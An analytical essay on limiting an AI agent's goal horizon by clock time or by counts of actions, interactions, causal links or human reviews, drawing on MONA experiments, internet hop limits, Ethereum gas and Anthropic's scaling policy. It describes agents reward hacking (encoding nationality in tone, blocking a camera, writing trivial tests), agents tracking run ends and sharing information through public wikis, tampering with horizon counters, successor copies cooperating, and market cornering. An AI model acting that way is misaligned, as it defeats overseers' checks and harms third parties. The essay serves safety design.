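The step limit adjusts for the agent's own acceleration, so it works perfectly if everything accelerates together. But when only the world speeds up, it is no better than a limit in minutes. An agent tested in 2025 and never changed would still take one step a minute, while other systems could go through 60 rounds of reacting to each other after each step.

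A step limit does restrict steering in every row of the table. An agent with 100 steps can respond to what it observes at most 100 times. If each attempt takes at least one step, the plan to take over a payment system, which needed about 200 attempts on average, would practically never succeed within 100 steps, even if every reply came instantly. The limit does not restrict effects that spread without the agent's help.

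A step limit also doesn't limit how much ordinary time passes. If the agent can choose to wait an hour at each step, its 100 steps can last more than four days.

### A horizon of one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built the training method in *MONA* around the shortest possible step horizon. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by coordinating two or more steps in a strategy its designers would reject.

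Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its own reward plus the rewards that the agent goes on to earn. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", leaves out the later rewards. In a state s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Dropping the later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer, who makes the estimate without seeing the outcome. A chess coach could train a pupil this way by rating each move as it is played, without using the result of the game.

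Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The team compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate tests it had never seen. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better code. The team had to instruct the model to program badly at the start, because it was already too good at such tasks for training to make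 a difference.

The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, and its score rose above what was possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an honest agent could, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

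The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. Here the researchers varied the horizon directly. An agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without cheating.

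The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In the loan setting, the team tried basing approval on the decision of a second, fixed copy of the model that had read the summary. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned despite the one-step horizon.

### What MONA leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step reward hacks. It only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would create for them, and an agent might still pursue them for other reasons. MONA also does nothing to prevent harmful strategies that fit into one step. It may reduce performance, since an overseer can't approve a brilliant move that no person understands. The team doesn't recommend it for present systems.

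In the 2023 report, Carlsmith had already discussed a similar arrangement, in which a system trains on short episodes but its rewards reflect an overseer's view of the long-term results. If this works as intended, the system may come to want those results for their own sake, and its goal then extends as far into the future as the overseer's judgment does. That judgment is also imprecise. An overseer may see that a company is likely to do well in three years but miss the damage it does to others along the way, so the system could learn a long-term goal that nobody chose.

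The method also depends on the size of a step. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so one step might be a turn in a conversation or a single request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps well below the smallest size that could do unacceptable harm, but they admit that nobody knows what that size is for a far more capable system. It depends as much on the agent's surroundings as on its skill. A request that once put a form on a clerk's desk might now start an automated process that moves money through several banks before the agent receives an answer. As the world speeds up, more can happen within even a one-step horizon, unless the overseer foresees what the request will set off.

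In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath has started to test what happens when the approval comes from a less reliable source. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the DeepMind team's published data on the grid. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a small model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

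An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million.

### Turns, tokens and minutes

People who run agents based on language models can also limit how much an agent does before it stops. They can cap the number of turns (in each turn, the model reads its situation and responds), tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) or tool calls (such as running a program or searching the web). Or they can stop the agent after a set number of minutes.

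Only the last of these limits is measured in ordinary time. An agent writing 50 tokens a second takes about 33 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, and one writing 500 tokens a second takes just over 3 minutes. A cap on tokens lets both agents write the same amount, while a cap of 33 minutes lets the faster agent write ten times as much. A cap on tool calls limits neither writing nor time, because one call may check a date and another may start a calculation that runs overnight.

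These caps all limit how long the agent runs and leave its goal unchanged. The operator can enforce them from outside, so they work even if the agent has no idea how much time has passed.

### Can a language model tell how long it has worked?

A goal that covers only the next hour requires the agent to know roughly when the hour ends. A language model has no internal clock, and *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains why the text the model handles is only a partial substitute. The model could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced, if it knew its own speed, but it has nothing to count while it waits for a reply. A reply after ten seconds looks the same as one after ten days unless something in the text gives the time.

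Even when the text gives the time, models may not use it well. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, collected more than 1,800 conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user later asked about it again. People judged whether the agent should check again or rely on the earlier result. For example, it should check a share price again after an hour, but not the radius of the Earth. Without timestamps, the models matched these judgments about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

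Models also misjudge how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models predicted times four to seven times as long as the actual ones, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. Afterwards, their estimates could still be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Newer agents do much better at some of this. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told three agents to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They used 222 tasks and gave each agent three durations per task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, the company's equivalent. In separate tests, the agents predicted how long a task would take and estimated how long a finished one had taken.

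| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a request | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error in recall, without time cues | about 2.6 times | 5.4 times | about 2.6 times |

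Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how much time it was asked to take. On one question, it was asked to take 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before first checking a clock, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so it comes mainly from the models.

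Astra follows a requested time closely but is no better than Fable at forecasting how long a task will take. It seems to keep time by checking a clock. In the recall test, estimates were close to the truth when the record of the work contained timestamps and other clues. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five. This test covered only 23 tasks, and much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short questions.

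An agent that finishes on time hasn't necessarily used the time. Among 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then put itself to sleep in 14. In another 74, it went back over earlier work. A single sleep command can take up much of the requested time but counts as only one tool call, so the number of steps can be a poor measure of elapsed time. In a preliminary study, the correlation between the number of visible events in an agent's record and its running time was 0.91 in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex.

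Being able to track time could also help an agent work around a limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that probably came from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an outside signal to learn when their runs would end, and shared information with later runs through public wikis. An operator's timer still stops such agents on schedule. But if a goal covers only the next hour, the agent itself has to recognise when the hour is over, and a wrong clock would move its horizon.

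## What happened where engineers replaced a time limit with a count of events?

Engineers had to choose between time limits and event counts long before anyone proposed horizons for AI goals. How well the counts worked depended on what qualified as one event, who tallied them, and whether a new event could restart the count.

### From seconds to hops

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which machines called routers pass along until they reach their destination. If two routers each wrongly treat the other as the next stop, a packet can bounce between them forever. RFC 791, the 1981 standard for internet packets, therefore gave each packet a number called its "time to live". The sender sets the number, routers reduce it, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero.

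The time-to-live number in a packet stood for seconds, up to a maximum of 255. Routers usually hold a packet for much less than a second, so they would often have had no whole seconds to subtract. But RFC 791 required every module that handled a packet to subtract at least one, however little time had passed. The standard therefore describes the number as only an upper limit on the packet's lifetime, in wording quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. If each router takes a tenth of a second, a packet with 60 "seconds" to live expires after six seconds.

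A later standard for routers, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.3.1 Time to Live (TTL)*, describes the field as "effectively a hop count limit", where a hop is one step from router to router. It also made subtracting extra for long delays optional. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017), a newer packet standard, calls the field "Hop Limit" and explains that machines no longer have to limit how long a packet exists, though few if any had done so before. A packet can now wait an hour at one router and lose only one hop, so software that needs old packets to disappear on time has to check for them itself.

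The routers do the counting, so the sender can't manipulate the count after choosing the starting number, but the routers have to agree on what to count. Natalie (1985), in *Time to live values for IP networks*, complained that it was unclear what a "module" was. His own gateways, as people then called routers, subtracted one when a packet arrived and another when it left. Some older software subtracted five both times. A packet with a starting value of 30 could therefore get through about 30 present-day routers, 15 of Natalie's gateways, or three machines running the older software.

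### Short routes and fresh counts

A hop limit stops loops but hardly restricts where a packet can go. According to Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, the router standard advises senders to start the count above the internet's typical diameter, and preferably at more than twice that diameter. The diameter is the number of hops between computers at opposite ends of the network. It is usually no more than a few dozen, because one hop can cross a room or an ocean. A limit of 64 therefore allows a packet to reach almost any computer in the world.

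Lower limits can block wanted connections without keeping packets near their source. GNU's *TTL details*, part of the manual for a program that tests connections, notes that some systems gave ordinary packets a limit of 15 or 30 but test packets a limit of 255, so users could sometimes get an answer from a distant computer but not log in to it.

The count also covers only one packet. RFC 791 treats each packet as independent of all others, so a reply starts with a full count. Two computers can exchange messages for years even if none of their packets makes more than 64 hops. One packet can also prompt a program to send thousands of others, each with its own limit of 64 hops. A hop limit therefore does not limit causal depth, the length of the chain of events that a packet sets off.

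The GNU manual describes early Unix systems that answered a test packet without resetting its count, so a single count had to cover both the trip out and the reply.

### A budget for computation

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check together, and it can run programs. Each of these computers runs every program and must get the same result. *Computation And Turing-Completeness*, a chapter of Ethereum's founding white paper, warns that a malicious user could try to trap all the computers in an endless loop. They can't reject such programs in advance, because no general method can tell whether a given program will stop.

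A time limit would stop the loop, but the computers could record different outcomes. If the limit were two seconds and a program took 1.5 seconds on a fast computer and three on a slow one, the fast computer would record a result and the slow one a failure.

Ethereum instead gives each operation a fixed price in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use. Adding two numbers costs 3 units, and computing a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, costs at least 30. The total is the same on every machine, whatever its speed. If the gas runs out, the computers stop the program and undo its changes, but the sender still loses the gas, as Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Gas Cost in Ethereum* explains.

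Unlike a hop limit, gas gives heavier operations more weight, but people have to choose the weights. In 2016, attackers flooded Ethereum with operations that used little gas but were slow to run. Developers had to correct the weights in two successive upgrades.

Unlike a reply on the internet, a call from one Ethereum program to another doesn't get a new allowance, so a program can't escape the limit by passing its work to another. In an example from the white paper, a user calls program B with 1,000 units of gas. B uses 600 and then calls program C, which uses 300. When C finishes, B has 100 left.

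Gas still measures only computation, so a simple payment uses the same amount whether it transfers the equivalent of one dollar or a million. If that payment leads another person to make a payment, the second one has its own gas.

### Waiting for blocks

Bitcoin, another blockchain, adds payments to its record in batches called blocks. A user can lock a payment until a certain date, or until the coins it spends have reached a certain age. *Relative lock-time using consensus-enforced sequence numbers* (Friedenbach, BtcDrak and colleagues, 2015) lets users measure that age in blocks or in intervals of 512 seconds. A companion proposal, *CHECKSEQUENCEVERIFY*, allows the conditions on a coin to require a minimum age in either unit.

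These locks are useful when two people make many payments to each other privately and record only the final balance. If one of them tries to record an outdated balance, a lock can delay the withdrawal and give the other time to object. The objection has to get into a block to count. If blocks came unusually slowly, a lock of a few hours might expire after very few chances to object. A lock of 20 blocks always gives about 20 chances, though the other person still has to be watching to use them.

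Blocks arrive about every 600 seconds on average, so 144 blocks take about a day. The longest possible lock is 65,535 units, which is about 455 days if the units are blocks and 388 days if they are 512-second intervals.

The two units stay close because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of producing blocks after every 2,016 blocks, raising it if they have been coming too fast and lowering it if they have been coming too slowly. If the computing power used to produce blocks doubled, blocks would come every five minutes and a 144-block lock would last only 12 hours. Within about a week, the adjustment would bring the lock back to a day. Most events, including emails and purchases, have no such regulator, so the time it takes to reach a given count of them could change greatly.

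Even Bitcoin's time-based lock relies on the timestamps that producers attach to blocks, rather than on an ordinary clock. It takes the median of several recent timestamps so that a single false one has little effect.

### Why flying hours missed the danger

Air pressure stretches an airliner's cabin slightly each time the plane climbs, and the cabin relaxes as the plane descends. Repeated stretching can make small cracks grow. A ten-hour flight may cause little more of this damage than a half-hour flight to the same height, so engineers count flight cycles, each a take-off and a landing, as well as flying hours.

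On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper cabin tore off. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the plane. The crew landed safely with everyone else on board.

The plane had flown 35,496 hours and 89,680 cycles, according to *Boeing 737-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* calls the hours "substantial, but not excessive". But the average flight lasted only about 24 minutes. A plane making two-hour flights would have completed about a fifth as many cycles in the same hours.

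Cycles are a better measure of this damage, but some cycles do less damage than others. The *Aircraft Accident Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigated the accident, says that some of Aloha's flights were too short for the cabin to reach full pressure. So the plane had been through considerably fewer than 89,680 full cycles.

Neither unit measures every kind of wear. Salt and moisture can corrode a plane even when it isn't flying, so airlines also inspect planes after a certain number of months. A count also can't ensure that an inspection finds the damage. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect fatigue damage and failed bonds between metal sheets. A passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but did not tell the crew.

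### Compute as a trigger for safety tests

Anthropic has used both units to decide when to check its AI models for dangerous abilities. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, records how the rule changed.

| Version | When Anthropic had to make a new assessment |
|---|---|
| 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months |
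| 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to trained models |
| July 2026 | Every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model is much more capable or poses much greater risks |

Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. The 2026 policy uses these figures as an example of a year's progress, and treats 81-fold growth in a year as double that pace.

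If compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit in the 2024 rule would come first. At 81-fold growth, the fourfold increase takes 3.8 months and comes first. The compute trigger would bring tests forward as progress accelerated, without anyone rewriting the rule. The time limit is useful for improvements that involve little extra training, such as better tools for an existing model.

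However, tests also take time. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. A compute trigger could recreate that problem if progress became fast enough.

Raw computation is easier to measure than effective compute, but measuring it alone can miss an acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A trigger based only on raw computation would therefore not have brought the tests forward in response.

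The 2026 rule sets a deadline in days, but the count starts only when Anthropic makes a judgment about risk. The company has to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

A review tied to a calendar date can be badly out of date when models change quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

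That threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which is hard to measure. Anthropic revised its definition twice between April and July 2026. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with a document from the previous day, in which Anthropic said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold on its own. Both statements can be true, but the result depends heavily on whether the company assesses a single model or its whole research effort.

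Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Assessments would automatically become more frequent if development sped up. But the law would have to define what counts as a new model, or a developer could present a major change as a series of small updates.

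### When nobody can count the events

Anthropic has kept but shortened its time limit for the software flaws it reports to other organisations. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the old policies assumed fixes "moved at human speed". They also assumed that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Some repairs remain slow, so Anthropic will agree on longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and internet standards.

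If AI makes searches for flaws even faster, Anthropic may have to shorten the deadline again. The number of outsiders who have found a flaw would measure the danger more directly, but attackers don't announce what they find, so nobody can keep that count. Once people discover that attackers are using a flaw, Anthropic applies a separate seven-day deadline, which it has left unchanged.

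## Which events could an AI's horizon count, and where would each count fail?

Suppose a company that makes water pumps uses an AI agent to buy its parts. The agent's goal is to minimize its spending minus any income from reselling parts, counting only the first 24 hours after it starts work. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent negotiates with 20 suppliers at once. Each takes an hour to reply, so the agent can complete 24 rounds of message and reply a day with each supplier, or 480 in total. Each round takes five actions, such as reading a quote, checking stock and writing an answer, which makes 2,400 actions a day. A manager reviews the work once per eight-hour shift.

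The goal is flawed because it rewards cornering a market. The agent could buy most of the region's stock of one type of seal and sell it to rival pump makers at three times the price, while water companies wait for repairs. This takes 60 successive rounds of correspondence with each of ten distributors and earns nothing until the last round. At an hour per round, the plan takes 60 hours, so the agent has no reason to try it. But if the distributors hand their correspondence to AI systems that reply within a minute, the plan takes one hour.

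A designer could instead measure the horizon in another unit and set it to the amount that used to occur in a day. The table compares five such units with the original limit, assuming the agent keeps up with its suppliers.

| Horizon | Duration with one-minute replies | What the plan needs | Does the plan fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour | Yes |
| 2,400 actions by the agent | 24 minutes | 3,000 actions | No |
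| 480 interactions with outsiders | 24 minutes | 600 interactions | No |
| 24 links of causal depth | 24 minutes | 60 links | No |
| 24 typical reply times | 24 minutes | 60 reply times | No |
| Three scheduled human reviews | 24 hours | At most one review | Yes |

Four of the units rule out the plan again, but they also shorten the horizon to 24 minutes. Whether a purchase is good depends mostly on what happens after that, such as whether the parts arrive and fit. Someone would have to judge those things in advance, as the overseer does in MONA.

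### Counting what the agent does

The agent's own actions are the easiest events to count, because they run on the operator's computers or pass through them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around such agents, describes "hooks", pieces of code that operators attach to particular events, such as using a tool, writing a file or starting a sub-agent. An operator could put a counter at each of these points.

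However, people have no agreed way to divide activity into events. An order for 10,000 seals could count as one action, 20 or 10,000. The choice matters because an agent with a limited number of actions achieves more if each one does more. If a single tool call can write to all ten distributors and another can read all their replies, the plan to corner the market needs 300 actions instead of 3,000, and fits easily within the limit.

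Farquhar and colleagues recommend shrinking each step only until overseers can evaluate it accurately. They suspect that several steps are harder to evaluate than one step of the same total length, because the agent can adapt after each response. They add that a very long or powerful single step is also very hard to evaluate, so neither bundling actions nor splitting them up solves the problem.

The best fix is to count units that the agent can't choose, such as each recipient of a message and each item in an order. Another option is to count computation, which is harder to bundle but, like Ethereum's gas, is a poor measure of effects.

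The agent can also pass work to others. If it starts nine copies of itself and each has its own 2,400 actions, the group has 24,000. A shared allowance would prevent this, as it does for programs on Ethereum that call one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that whoever runs the software that distributes work among agents should oversee the whole chain, including sub-agents. That is feasible inside one company, but if the agent persuades a supplier's agent to do some of the work, the purchasing company can't count that agent's actions.

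### Counting dealings with outsiders

A horizon of 480 interactions counts only the agent's exchanges with people, organisations and systems outside the company, so the agent can compare quotes and check stock for any length of time. These exchanges are closer to what the limit is meant to confine. The operator can count them if they all pass through one gateway, as in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems. Those agents' only other route to the internet is their connection to the AI model.

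The main weakness is that one interaction can have very large consequences. The purchasing agent could sign a ten-year contract for a factory's entire output of seals, and this would use up no more of the 480 interactions than asking about the factory's opening hours.

A designer can give interactions different weights. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, suggests an "irreversibility budget". Each action has a score from 0, if people can fully undo it, to 1, if they can't undo it at all. When the running total of these scores reaches the budget, the agent has to stop and ask a person for new authorisation. The agent must also show which actions it plans to take and how much of the budget they would use.

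For the purchasing agent, asking a question might score 0, placing an order that the company can cancel 0.1, and signing a binding contract 1. A budget of 2 would then allow 20 such orders or two contracts. But the score measures only whether people can undo an action. Buying a box of screws that the company can't return scores 1, the same as signing the ten-year contract, so the designer also needs to limit how much money the agent can commit.

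The scores can also become outdated as the world speeds up. If a supplier's clerk processes orders each morning, the company can still cancel an order the afternoon before. Once the supplier's software ships goods within a minute, the same order is practically irreversible, so its score would have to rise even though the agent's action hasn't changed.

### Counting links in a chain

Causal depth counts the links in a chain of causes, and faster reactions fit more of those links into the same time. Each round of the plan depends on the previous reply, so the plan is 60 links deep however quickly the distributors answer. A horizon of 24 links would exclude the plan's profit, which comes later in the chain.

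Counting these events is difficult because nobody can see the whole chain. An order for seals may lead a distributor to order from a factory, the factory to buy more rubber, and the rubber producer to turn away another customer, but each company sees only its own part. Causes also combine, so if the rubber producer raises its price after 40 orders, nobody can tell from the records which order was responsible. Researchers have failed to settle a similar question about price changes in financial markets, where they have far better data.

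Depth also says nothing about breadth. If every event causes ten more, three links are enough to produce 1,110 further events.

Attaching a number to each order, like the hop limit on an internet packet, would partly fix the problem. Each recipient would lower the number by one and copy it onto any resulting orders or replies, whereas a hop limit starts afresh with each reply. This could work among companies that agreed to it. For messages to other companies, the purchasing company could assume the worst and count each message as using up all the remaining links. But almost any message to an outsider would then end the horizon, making the agent nearly useless for purchasing.

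### A day that shrinks as suppliers speed up

The company could still set the horizon in clock time but adjust it to the pace of its surroundings. A horizon of 24 typical reply times lasts a day if suppliers take an hour to reply, but only 24 minutes if they take a minute. Researchers made a similar adjustment when they shortened their window to match the speed of the futures market. The company can measure reply times from its own messages, or an industry body could publish them.

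A horizon based on suppliers' average reply time works badly when only some suppliers speed up. If the ten seal distributors reply in a minute and the other ten suppliers still take an hour, the average is about half an hour, which gives a horizon of about 12 hours. The agent can corner the market in one hour because it deals only with the seal distributors.

Basing the horizon on the fastest suppliers would solve this, but one very fast supplier could then make the horizon too short for useful work with the others. The company would also have to update the figure often, because with monthly updates the horizon could stay 60 times too long for weeks after the suppliers switched to AI. The measurements should come from correspondence that doesn't involve the agent, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could affect how long its horizon lasts.

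### Counting chances for a person to step in

Human review is the unit most directly connected with safety. Each opportunity for review lets a person see what the agent has done or intends to do, and stop or change it. But with three reviews a day on a fixed schedule, the agent now takes 48,000 actions between reviews instead of 800.

Making the agent pause for a review after every 800 actions would fix this. Three reviews would then cover 2,400 actions, which again rules out the plan. But at the new pace, the agent would need 180 reviews a day. If each takes ten minutes, that is 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four full-time managers. The Singapore document says that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility.

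The quality of the reviews matters as well as their number. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, warns that reviews get worse when requests come too often or leave too little time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve requests by reflex. It suggests automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. How well this works depends heavily on how accurately the software sorts the actions.

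*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

Such tests would show how much protection a count of three reviews gives. If each review catches a bad plan 80% of the time, and the reviews are independent, fewer than 1% of bad plans get past all three. If tired reviewers catch only 20%, about half get past. Reviews by the same person from the same records are not independent, so more bad plans would probably get through than these figures suggest.

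An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval applies to one exact request and expires after a time, so the agent can't use it for something else.

### Who keeps the count?

Only savings made before the horizon count towards the agent's goal, so the agent may gain if the horizon arrives late. This gives it a reason to interfere with whatever measures the horizon, for example by stopping and starting an internal clock, a form of tampering that Carlsmith mentions. A count of actions has the same weakness if the agent keeps the count itself or can change the records it is based on.

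The operator should therefore keep the counter outside the agent's control and check it against independent records, such as bank statements and suppliers' invoices. This protects a limit on how long the agent runs, but may not be enough for a horizon on its goal. If the agent has learned a goal that refers to the number on the counter rather than the events themselves, it still has a reason to try to change that number.

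A count of events can also fail where an accurate clock wouldn't, because the count stops when the agent does nothing. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 2,399 of its 2,400 actions, ends with a standing order, and then waits. Its horizon, which was supposed to represent one day, never arrives, so the savings from that order keep counting toward its goal with no time limit.

Counting idle time would fix this. If every 36 seconds of waiting used up one action, 2,400 actions would last at most 24 hours.

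### When today's agent works for tomorrow's

The company will still want cheap parts tomorrow, so it will probably start a new copy of the agent each morning. Each copy has a limit of 24 rounds, so none has a reason to begin a plan that takes 60. But three copies in a row could complete the plan if the first two did the preparatory work for the third.

Suppose a copy can spend $1,000 on preparations that save the next day's copy $3,000. If every copy does this, each one after the first comes out $2,000 ahead. If none does, none of them gains anything. A copy does best if its predecessor prepares but it doesn't, since it then gains the full $3,000.

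This suggests that the cooperation would break down. Today's copy can see what yesterday's copy did, take the benefit and do nothing for tomorrow's copy, because yesterday's copy has finished and can't take anything back. An agent that cares only about what its actions cause today therefore has no reason to prepare for tomorrow.

I think this objection is right about that kind of agent, but the company might end up with another kind. Suppose it tries two versions of the agent for 30 days each and keeps the one with the higher average daily savings. The version that always prepares averages $1,900 and the version that never prepares averages $0, so the company would keep the one that prepares, even though each day's score covers only that day. That agent doesn't have to understand why it prepares or want to help its successors.

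The company could avoid this by choosing at random which version works each day. The version that prepares would then average about $500 and the other about $1,500, because both would benefit equally from earlier preparations. But the company would also give up harmless preparation, such as building a good relationship with a supplier.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses a similar situation to test learning systems. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always increases its reward in the current round but reduces its reward in the next. A system that cares only about the present should always defect, so it fails the test if it learns to cooperate. The paper concludes that making a learner short-sighted is harder than it seems.

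A kind of reasoning called superrationality might lead a short-sighted agent to act as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an article on a discussion forum, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it ends up with −9 points instead of the 0 it would get by refraining.

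Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth time step. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is one of those later agents would expect to lose points by pressing. A purchasing agent that doesn't know whether it is the first copy or the hundredth could be in this position. Language models are also often poor at judging time.

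The article proposes a "dumb decision theory" as a repair. An agent that followed it would always defect against its copies, never doubt which agent it is, and never change how it reasons or create an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets most of these conditions. But an agent that followed causal decision theory might see that it would do better by reasoning differently, and change itself.

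In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, one reader suspects that giving an agent such a theory would be about as hard as giving it the right goal. Another argues that current training methods mostly reward individual actions, which encourages defection, and that choosing between whole agents by their results could encourage cooperation. The company's 30-day trial is a way of choosing between whole agents by their results.

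Even a single agent can have this problem if its window moves. Farquhar and colleagues note that when the window covers more than one step, rewards beyond it still influence the agent's later actions, which in turn affect the rewards inside the window. They find the result hard to predict, but expect it to be less harmful than ordinary long-term planning.

### Stopping at whichever limit comes first

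Since each unit misses something, a designer could set limits on several and end the horizon as soon as the agent reaches any one limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* already proposes a similar combination for controlling agents while they run, with budgets for tool calls, tokens, spending and the number of changes in a given period. It also proposes halting an agent that keeps failing to fix the same problem or keeps making forbidden requests, and passing the case to a person.

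*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule, that an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set amount. It treats purchases as irreversible, so a purchasing agent would have to ask before every order.

Suppose the pump company's horizon ends after 24 hours, 480 interactions or $50,000 of commitments the company can't cancel, whichever comes first. An agent that waits reaches the time limit, one that exchanges messages quickly reaches the interaction limit, and one that signs the ten-year contract reaches the spending limit. An agent that tries to avoid the interaction limit by packing more purchases into each interaction reaches the spending limit sooner.

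Some harmful actions would still get past the limits. Sending a false report of a seal shortage to one trade newsletter costs nothing and uses a single interaction, but it could raise prices across the region that afternoon. The limits can also fail together. If each has an independent 10% chance of missing a harmful plan, all three will miss it in only one case in a thousand, but if they all rely on the same faulty record, they could miss it in one case in ten.

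The combination also makes successors more important. With one-minute replies, the agent reaches 480 interactions after 24 minutes, so the company would need 60 runs to cover a day. If software restarts the agent automatically, those runs total 28,800 interactions, and two consecutive runs are enough to carry out the plan to corner the market. If a manager spends ten minutes deciding on each restart, the 60 decisions take ten hours a day.

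### A sealed room

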